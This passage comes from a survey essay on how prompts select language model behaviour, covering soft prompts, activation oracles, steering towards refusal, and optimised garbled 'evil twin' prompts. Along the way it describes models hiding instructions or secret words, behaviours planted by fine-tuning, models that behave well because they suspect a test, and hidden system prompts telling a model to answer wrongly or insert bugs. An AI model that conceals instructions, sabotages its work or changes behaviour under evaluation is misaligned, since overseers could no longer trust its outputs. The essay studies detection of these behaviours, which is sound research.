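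Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't add a completely new one. They leave open how far this applies to large models. These models have so many attention patterns that it is hard to name a task none of them could serve.

### A result that seems to contradict it

A few months later, the same researchers proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) explains why this is consistent with the earlier result, despite appearing to contradict it. The approximation uses attention to the prefix and never needs to change attention among the content tokens.

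The construction of Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, shows how this can happen. Each prompt vector stores a location xᵢ and a value yᵢ, and the query x attends most to the vectors stored nearest to it:

output(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly attention falls off with distance. For example, to approximate x², we could store the values 0, 1 and 4 at locations 0, 1 and 2. At x = 1, the output is 1.21 with h = 0.5 and 1.001 with h = 0.25. The content is a single token, so there is no relative attention among content tokens to change.

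Such a prompt is a lookup table, and writing it requires already knowing the function. It can also be very long. For the smoothest functions that Hsu and Lai consider, with ten-dimensional inputs, halving the error bound takes a prompt with about 64 times as many vectors.

The positive and negative results also apply to different networks. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, but a trained model may not be that transformer. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes small datasets that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise through soft prompts. Hsu and Lai's result holds for nearly all random weights, so it doesn't depend on a special design. But their network has one layer and is untrained, so success with a soft prompt may not reflect anything a model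 learned in training.

### Two coins

Prompts face a different limit when a model infers its task as a Bayesian would. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* trained small networks to predict coin flips, with each coin's probability of heads drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. It then searched for prefixes that would make the networks predict well for a narrower set of coins.

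For a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors gave the best possible predictions. None of the possible sequences of six real flips did as well. For an even mixture of two coins, with 0.2 and 0.8 chances of heads, no prefix gave the best possible predictions, even with 25 soft vectors, but fine-tuning all the weights did.

A prefix of real flips can't make the model match the mixture. Under the mixture, the chance of heads should be 0.68 after one head and very close to 0.8 after ten in a row. With no prefix, an ideal predictor trained on all coins gives 0.67 and 0.92, and the second figure is too high. A prefix of three heads and three tails lowers the chance after ten heads to 0.78, but it also lowers the chance after one head to 0.56. This happens because flips can only narrow the range of likely coins around one value, and the mixture has two separate values.

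Bayes' rule doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, so their failure was an experimental finding. For prompts made of real flips, the theory predicts the failure without a search. An account of prompting should provide this kind of prediction, but doing so requires knowing exactly which tasks the network trained on.

### When the prompt doesn't settle the task

Even if a model can do a task, the prompt may not tell it which task the user wants. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat prompting as communication through a limited channel. The user knows the task and writes a prompt, the system interprets or rewrites it, and a solver acts on what remains. They give four conditions for reliable task inference:

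1. Objective alignment: the behaviour the user wants is the behaviour the system aims for.
2. Task representability: for every task, some prompt produces the right predictions.
3. Task identifiability: the user's prompt determines the task completely.
4. Information preservation: interpretation and rewriting lose nothing about the task.

If too little information about the task gets through, some error is unavoidable. Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, which together make up a share α of everything the user might want. Let δ be the least average error, measured by KL divergence, from treating any two of them alike, and let B be the most information about the task that can reach the solver. Then

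average error ≥ αδ [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

and if the bracket is negative it counts as zero. With 1,024 tasks, log K is 10 bits. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket is 1 − 5/10, so with α = 1 and δ = 0.2 the average error is at least 0.1. More training data or a better solver cannot reduce it.

Mguni and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Severities of 0.31 and 0.39 produce the same report, so the best a model can do is assume 0.35 for both. The ten-point scale causes this error, and the patient could avoid it by writing a more precise number. One token from the gpt oss vocabulary can carry up to 17.6 bits, so ten tokens could in principle distinguish far more tasks than anyone has. The theorem therefore applies to what people actually write and what the system keeps of it. Follow-up questions can increase how much information people give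 and how much the system keeps, and Mguni and colleagues suggest interaction as a remedy.

A second theorem covers failures of objective alignment. Suppose the right probability that a patient needs urgent care is 0.9, but a safety rule stops the model from going above 0.6. The KL divergence between the right answer and the model's is then at least 0.23, however clear the prompt is. If this happens in a tenth of cases, the average divergence is at least 0.023. The theorem assumes that the model always stays within its limits, which real models don't. Petrov and colleagues take the success of hostile prompts as evidence that safety training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them.

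### Counting the vectors a behaviour needs

Soft prompts can measure how far a behaviour is from a model's ordinary conduct. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) defines the *conditional distance* of a behaviour as the smallest number of optimised input vectors that brings the model's loss on it down to a chosen threshold. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct token. Where there is no natural threshold, one can look for saturation, the point at which adding another vector no longer noticeably lowers the loss. The weights stay fixed, so the measurement concerns what inputs alone can bring out.

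In one test, Nordby trained soft prompts to make a small chat model, TinyLlama, predict ordinary web text again, as a stand-in for undoing its chat training. The loss was 2.3342 without a soft prompt, 2.2958 with 16 vectors and 2.2935 with 64. These figures exaggerate how much of the chat training was undone, because the same procedure also lowered the original model's loss, from 2.3097 to 2.2848 with 64 vectors. Part of the gain probably came from adapting to the web text, which differed from TinyLlama's training data. The gap between the two models is a fairer measure, and it shrank by about two-thirds, from 0.0245 to 0.0087. The chat model still tended to write dialogue, but it became much more likely to behave badly as an assistant.

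Other tests used the Pythia models, a family of small base models. These are losses for the version with 160 million parameters:

| Soft vectors | Repeating one token | Pathfinding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 256 | – | – | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 0.91 |

Repetition is very close by this measure. In the pathfinding task, the model saw a small grid with obstacles and had to give the moves from one point to another. The loss levelled off at around 16 vectors, but Nordby had to stop training early and couldn't determine the exact saturation point.

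For chess, the model had to predict the moves of recorded games. The loss kept falling over hundreds of vectors, but the best model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors mostly improved surface features, such as the format of the moves. A model can therefore have a low loss on chess text without being able to play, so the measured distance depends on whether the loss captures text prediction or playing ability.

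### What a failed search shows

A failed search over ordinary text is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the coin experiment, for example, six soft vectors succeeded where every sequence of six flips had failed. A search can also miss a text prompt that works. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of bounded length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so a fast method that worked for every transformer would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so searching an ordinary model may be much easier, but success isn't guaranteed in general.

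A failed search with soft prompts is better evidence, because gradient descent can use the network's internals to improve the prompt. Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning fails, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. But the search can also fail because the prompt was trained poorly. With 64 soft vectors, Nordby's smallest model repeated a nine-token string almost perfectly (a loss of 0.005) but did worse on a five-token string (0.32). The shorter string should be no harder, and Nordby attributes the result to unstable training, so testing only that string would have led someone to underestimate the model.

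Even if no prompt can produce a behaviour, a small amount of training may still produce it. Petrov and colleagues' network learned to count repeated elements when fine-tuned with LoRA, which used no more parameters than the prefix that had failed. So a negative result about prompts doesn't rule out the behaviour in a model whose weights people can download and change.

Nordby has proposed a contest to find out how far to trust these searches. One side fine-tunes a model to show some behaviour on certain inputs, and the other tries to bring it out with soft prompts alone. If fine-tuning can plant behaviours that soft prompts never bring out, then failing to find unsafe behaviour with soft prompts is poor evidence that a model is safe. It is much better evidence if large collections of soft prompts always bring out the planted behaviours.

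The contest would provide a known answer, which an ordinary evaluation lacks. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour, and a soft-prompt search finds nothing. If such searches miss 5% of planted behaviours, the chance falls to about 5%. If they miss half, it falls only to 33%. These figures assume that planted behaviours are as hard to find as those a model picks up in ordinary training, which the contest couldn't establish.

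## Can we tell what a prompt has selected before the model answers?

A model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of an answer. If a developer can tell from the activations at the end of the prompt what sort of answer is coming, they could block a bad one before the model generates it. Reading these activations takes a single run on the prompt, which uses much less compute than sampling hundreds of answers. But it is a weaker kind of prediction than working out what a prompt will do from its text, because it requires running the model.

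### Scoring a prompt for a trait

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find it automatically from a description of the trait in words. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, to help people design chatbots. They built each vector in five steps:

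1. Another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts for the trait. For empathy, one prompt in a pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. Haiku also wrote 40 situations likely to bring out the trait, such as a friend losing a job.
3. Llama responded to every situation under every system prompt, giving 400 answers.
4. A third model rated each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the encouraging prompts if they scored above 50, and answers to the discouraging prompts if they scored below 50.
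5. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and then over answers, and subtracted the discouraged average from the encouraged one.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used Chen and colleagues' procedure to make vectors for 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic". To score a new system prompt, one takes the activation a at its last token and measures how far it extends along the persona vector b:

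s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

If a is (3, 1) and b is (3, 4), the score is 13/5, or 2.6.

Karny and colleagues tested the scores on 25 new system prompts per trait. Haiku had written five prompts to express the trait at each level from 1 to 5. The correlation between level and score was between 0.85 and 0.95 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, about 0.75 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.58 for hallucination. They used these same prompts to choose which layer to read, so the correlations are probably a little too high.

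A bigger problem is that the level is the one requested in the prompt, and the answers may not have shown it. The test shows that the activation at the end of the prompt contains the request, but this adds little, because anyone can recognize a request for extreme toxicity by reading the prompt.

These correlations also depend on the prompts being very different from one another. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 over all five levels, which means the level explains 81% of the variation in scores. If scores rise in a straight line with equal scatter at every level, the level explains only 35% of the variation among prompts at levels 4 and 5 alone, and the correlation falls to 0.59. Within a single level there is no correlation to measure, although two prompts at that level may lead to quite different answers. The same caution applies when Chen and colleagues use the projection to predict the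 trait in the coming answer. A high correlation over a mixture of encouraging and discouraging prompts is weak evidence that the score can rank two ordinary prompts that differ by a sentence.

The scores also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

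They then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed from the persona scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The researchers conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but this assumes the scores are correct. Without ratings of what the chatbots wrote, the scores could equally be wrong. Showing people the scores increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their prompts.

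### A reading that works as a switch

For some purposes a yes or no is enough. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a reading of the prompt to decide whether to steer the model towards refusing. Ordinary steering with a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their version changes an activation h as follows:

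new h = h + f(sim(h, projection of h on c)) · α · v

The vector v pushes the model towards refusal, and α sets the strength of the push. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, and sim is the cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The function f is 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, if h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection of h onto c is (3, 0), and the similarity between h and this projection is 0.6. If the chosen side is above 0.5, f is 1.

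To find c, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of everyday instructions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. A search then chose the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the two sets. They tested the switch on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, with these results for three of the seven models:

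| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

This method successfully uses a reading to control behaviour, but whether its error rate is acceptable depends on what share of requests are harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the steered Qwen model would refuse about 24 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped.

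The similarity score is harder to interpret than the results suggest, because it doesn't necessarily measure how harmful a prompt is. The method finds a direction along which two sets of prompts differ and a threshold for separating them. In Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule to refuse when the similarity was *below* 0.048, so the harmful prompts were the ones that overlapped less with the "harmful" vector.

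The switch can also restrict a model to one subject by making it refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. In general, it worked better for categories whose prompts were further in meaning from the others, as measured by a separate model that saw only the text. In most categories, the switch did better than instructing the model to stick to the subject. But if distance between texts predicts how well the switch works, a filter that reads only the text might achieve much of the same effect.

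### Descriptions in words

Trait scores and switches require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to answer open questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the model under study, rescaled to match the magnitude of the activation already there. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activation.

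They tested the oracles on information that the models had learned to conceal, or that was absent from the prompt:

| What the oracle had to recover | Model under study | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, which the model obeys but won't reveal | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% |
| A secret word the model gives hints about | Gemma-2-9B | 21% |
| Facts about invented people, learned in fine-tuning | Three open models | About 14% |
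| The same kind of facts | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% |

The best earlier methods of reading the internals got 52% on the first task and 4% on the second. The oracles did better, but they were still wrong in 41% of cases on the task closest to our question, and far more often on the others. Karvonen and colleagues add that an oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty and will often answer when its confidence is low. On the invented people, the open models themselves were right over 80% of the time when asked directly.

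Even when an oracle answers correctly, it may not be reading what the model has inferred. It could reconstruct the prompt's words from the activation and then work out the answer from those words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason the oracles are hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks the methods' descriptions added nothing to what a model could get from the input text.

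An oracle also needs training questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement with a pair of models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

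average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The researchers' reconstructor explained 60 to 80% of the variation between activations, in models that included Claude Opus 4.6. A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would explain none of it. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries and then penalising it for moving far from its starting distribution.

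The descriptions contain many false details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give an example from Qwen3-8B in which the source text is a Korean language programme's announcement that the winner of an event will receive Cornell gift cards. The description correctly conveys a university event about Korean, but places it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from the Claude models also usually get the theme right even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. A reader could probably rely on such a description to tell whether a prompt has set a task in law or in medicine, but not to learn the name of a person or a drug.

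Longer training doesn't solve this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. This is partly because the objective scores a single guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues propose rewarding a description for how well it captures the whole spread of activations.

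Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using these rewards and penalties only for a short phase at the end improved accuracy with little harm to other measures, except that the descriptions became less sensitive to steering.

They also found evidence that the descriptions contain information a model can't report. Qwen3-8B tried to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the document itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the document and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either. So for a small model, having a stronger model read the prompt may still work better than describing the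 small model's activations.

### Seeing a rhyme in advance

The clearest case of detecting a model's answer before it writes it comes from a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," a Claude model tends to end the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented this word as a possible ending at the end of the first line. They used an attribution graph, which breaks the activations for one prompt into features and uses arrows to show the estimated contribution of each feature to later features and to the output.

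An attribution graph, like the circuits of Franco and colleagues, describes a single run. It also depends on the features it is built from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, one source of such features, can miss concepts unpredictably, and that a person or a model still has to interpret each feature. A graph can therefore leave out a cause or mislabel it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.6 with their autoencoder. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. To check whether the rabbit affected the rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at the line break. When they added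 it with enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit is better evidence than the forecast, because a person might also guess "rabbit" from a carrot and the words "grab it". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in reconstruction.

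### Asking the model afterwards

Everything so far requires access to the network's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use only outputs. After the model has answered, they ask about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" The feature for question qⱼ is the probability of "yes" after the original question x and answer a:

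zⱼ = p(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

A linear classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine these probabilities. The answers only need to vary with what the classifier is trained to predict, and don't have to be honest or even sensible.

On two sets of open-ended factual questions, a classifier using the answers to follow-up questions predicted whether the model's answers were right better than a linear probe on the activation at the last token. It also transferred better when Sam and colleagues trained each classifier on one set and tested it on the other, using Llama-3-70B. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The follow-up classifier scored 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, while the activation probe scored 0.49 and 0.50. A probe on thousands of numbers can easily learn quirks of one dataset, which is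 harder with only fifty answers as input. The probe was also simple and used only one token, so another way of reading the activations might have done better.

They also tested whether the questions could reveal a hidden system prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly or to put bugs in its code. These are the accuracies, with 50% as chance:

| Task | Model | One question about confidence, before answering | Next-token probabilities | All follow-up questions |
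|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Factual questions | GPT-4o-mini | 57.3% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Code | GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 88.5% | 100% |

These figures are high for a method that uses only the model's outputs. It couldn't be compared with an activation probe because OpenAI doesn't give access to these models' activations. The next-token probabilities did nearly as well on the factual questions, so the follow-up questions added little there.

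Most of the method's evidence comes after the model answers, so it addresses a slightly different question from ours. Sam and colleagues asked the model only one question beforehand, about its confidence, and the responses were barely better than chance at detecting the system prompt. A warning after the answer is still in time if the answer is code that nobody has run, but too late if an agent has just sent an email. The classifier also needs labelled examples of the kind of interference it should detect, and Sam and colleagues don't claim that it explains the model's behaviour.

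### Two causes of the same answer

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that studying a model through its inputs and outputs is a science in its own right. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording scores best on a task. In prompt science, researchers make claims that an experiment could refute, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy in mathematics. Most of what we know about the abilities of language models, including in-context learning, came from work of this kind. Holtzman and Tan add that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had.

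One of their examples concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Earlier researchers found that GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. They found this without looking inside the network, and from it we can predict that a shift of 8 will probably fail before anyone runs the prompt. None of the activation methods above can make a prediction that early, because they all have to run the prompt first.

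Holtzman and Tan concede that interpretability is better at detecting small differences in a model's processing. Their example is two algorithms, called the clock and the pizza, that small networks can learn for the same kind of addition. Two networks that give the right sum have the same output even if they use different algorithms.

The difference can matter a great deal in a chat. If a model agrees with a user's false claim, it may be mistaken or flattering the user, and a developer would correct these in different ways. Bazzani and Mossing built a simple version of this problem. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose wrongly, a judge had to decide from a description of the activation at the last square whether the mark had caused the error. The descriptions became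 more informative early in training. After that, neither further training nor access to more layers and positions helped.

To find out which judgements were right, the researchers removed the mark and asked Qwen the question again. The mark had caused the error if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. Holtzman and Tan recommend this kind of behavioural experiment. A second prompt can often separate two causes that can't be told apart from one output. Bazzani and Mossing also report that Karvonen and three co-authors tested whether several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and none did better than reading the transcript.

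That is a poor result for the second of our four tests, but the activations can still suggest a new hypothesis and an experiment to test it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the activations suggested a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and this showed up before the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the more obvious explanation by changing the vodka to champagne, and the model still replied in Russian. They then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

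Behavioural experiments are least useful when the model may be reacting to the experiment. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test gives the same answers in testing as one that would behave well anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned such suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. The descriptions may reveal what the model suspects, but they would show the same pattern if they only reflected how much the text looks like a test. Rewriting the prompt can't separate these explanations, because it changes the text and the suspicion together. Steering changes the activations but not the text, as when Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 away from recognising a test. It can therefore separate the explanations if the vector changes little besides the suspicion.

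## Why do some unreadable prompts work as well as readable ones?

Rewriting a prompt usually changes the model's behaviour, but a search program can turn most of a prompt into gibberish and leave the answers much the same. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) call the result an evil twin in *Prompts have evil twins*. For example, the twin of "Describe the star formation process." begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect".

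### Matching a prompt's output

Let p\* be the original prompt and p a candidate replacement. The search tries to minimise the KL divergence between the answers the two prompts produce:

KL(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(y | p\*) − log P(y | p)], over answers y drawn using p\*

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to find the p that makes a sample of answers to the original prompt most probable. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 100 prompts from Vicuna-7B, a small post-trained model.

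Tokens can't change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. The researchers used a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which replaces one token at a time:

1. Start from a random string or a readable guess.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the sample answers more probable.
3. Run the model on some of these replacements and keep the best.
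4. Repeat.

For comparison, GPT-4 saw the same answers and guessed what prompt could have produced them. For the star prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the garbled twin. In a 100-token answer, a divergence of 4.4 means each token is on average about 4% less probable than under the original prompt, and 16.3 means about 15% less. GCG ended closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from a random prompt.

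A low divergence is weaker evidence of similar behaviour than it seems. A prompt that gave exactly the original's distribution 1.2% of the time, and something unrelated otherwise, would also have a divergence of 4.4. It is therefore important to check the twins' outputs as well, and GPT-4 judged that 71 of the 100 Vicuna responses answered the original prompt faithfully and 22 did so partly. The search also fails on some prompts. For the bare statement "I started eating healthier.", the best string it found had a divergence of 17.7.

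The search objective doesn't reward readability, which largely explains why the resulting prompts are unreadable. Very few of the possible ten-token strings are sentences, so if even a tiny fraction of the rest have the right effect, a search will nearly always find one of those first.

The twins also work on other models, which is more surprising. Prompts optimised on Vicuna got the top rating in 75 cases out of 100 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. But these searches started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and many twins still contained the important words, such as "aerate soil". *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) searches for noisy strings that models can translate back into the original sentence. Models could answer questions about passages rewritten as such strings, so the strings can carry a good deal of ordinary meaning.

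### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed garbled prompts token by token. They used GCG to obtain 208 ten-token strings, each of which made Pythia-6.9B, a base model, produce a specific continuation exactly, usually part of a sentence. Matching one continuation is easier than matching a whole distribution.

Of the strings, 73% could be shortened without changing the continuation, by 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill all ten places, so some tokens are probably padding. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually formed a natural word sequence with the start of the continuation.

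Next they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens, which the researchers call fillers, had hundreds of often unrelated substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Others, the keywords, had only a few, with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Keywords can affect the output much as they would in a sentence. In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

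The strings are still more than lists of keywords, because the order of their tokens matters. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the model produced almost none of the original continuation, even if the last token stayed in place. Some neighbouring tokens may be pieces of a single word or phrase, which shuffling would break up.

The four authors also marked which tokens looked important. The tokens they chose had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the authors had already seen the continuation, so this shows that people can partly explain a garbled prompt afterwards, not that they could have predicted its effect.

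Ordinary text gave similar results. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation. The remaining text was often a telegraphic list. A readable prompt may therefore work for much the same reasons as an unreadable one, and many of its words may matter to a human reader but hardly affect the model's next few tokens.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured a token's influence by deleting it and calculating the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. They tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories, whose tokens were whole words. For the story model, deleting the full stop from "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." gave a divergence of 17.8, while deleting "Bob" gave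 1.1. In the sentence's garbled counterpart, deleting the final exclamation mark gave 14.0, and deleting the next most influential token gave 2.6. This makes sense, because without the final mark the model has to finish a sentence instead of starting a new one. In base models, the most influential token was most often punctuation, while nouns were the largest group among lower-ranked tokens. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern.

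The clearest difference was that garbled prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Their tokens were also spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Normalised entropy, which is 1 when every token used appears equally often, was 0.90 for the story model's garbled prompts and 0.71 for its natural ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give these tokens a stronger effect during the search.

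The studies differ on how much of a garbled prompt is padding. In the original evil-twins experiments, replacing a token with the special "unknown" token usually did more damage to a garbled prompt than to a natural one. However, the "unknown" token may itself be disruptive. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of alternative replacements and found more varied effects.

### Similar answers from different activations

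Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that a network can give similar answers to a garbled prompt and a natural one without first turning them into the same internal state. They took the activation at each prompt's last token and trained a classifier to tell garbled prompts from natural ones, using only the few components that differed most on average. The classifier was highly accurate. The same method did little better than chance at telling one set of natural prompts from another, or natural prompts from random ones. The result for random prompts is odd, since random strings ought to be easy to recognise.

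The components that distinguish garbled prompts from natural ones aren't necessarily what makes the garbled prompts work. When researchers set these components to zero, the outputs changed a lot, but in most layers they changed about as much for natural prompts as for garbled ones. A monitor could use these components to flag a suspicious prompt without being able to predict its effect.

The researchers also converted the activations at every layer into token probabilities and compared each garbled prompt with its natural twin. In post-trained models, the probabilities were similar in the early layers, differed in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. The similarity at the end arises partly because the researchers kept only pairs whose outputs had a divergence of 10 or less. The difference in the middle layers suggests that the network can reach similar answers through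 different computations, although probabilities read from those layers are only a rough guide to what the network computes there.

### Getting a model to describe a soft prompt

Soft prompts are even harder to read because they consist of vectors rather than tokens. Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2022 that replacing each vector with the nearest token can produce text that is irrelevant to the task or even contradicts it, even though the soft prompt works well.

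In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) had the model describe its own soft prompts. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model on the soft prompt and records the activations at one layer. It then gives the model several task descriptions, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", followed by placeholders. At a chosen layer, it replaces the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones, and the model writes its own description. For a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral".

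The researchers scored the descriptions by how many of the task's labels they contained and how many words they shared with reference descriptions. They saved copies of each soft prompt during training and compared these scores with each copy's accuracy on the task. As accuracy rose, the descriptions generally became more faithful to the task. Longer soft prompts also gave better descriptions.

This measure of faithfulness compares the description with the task the developers had in mind, and a soft prompt can learn something else. Two further results are therefore more useful:

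- **Missing labels.** On a task with five grades of sentiment, the soft prompts reached only 50 to 60% accuracy. Their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". Soft prompts with such descriptions labelled 40% of the "great" reviews as merely "good".
- **Shortcuts.** In a well-known dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, certain words give away the answer. When a description mentioned one of these words, the model tended to overpredict the answer associated with it. When no such word appeared, there was no bias on average.

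In both cases, the description revealed a fault that the task's official name would have hidden, so the description passes our test of error detection.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes one way to test a text translation of a soft prompt: compare how well the model performs with each. InSPEcT's descriptions often fail this test, although Ramati and colleagues did not design them to replace soft prompts. One description of a news-sorting prompt listed all four correct topics and an extra one. Used as a prompt, it got 8.4% of the articles right, compared with 95% for the soft prompt. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model was probably not answering with the required labels. A description of the film-review prompt did better, getting 75% compared with the soft prompt's 90%.

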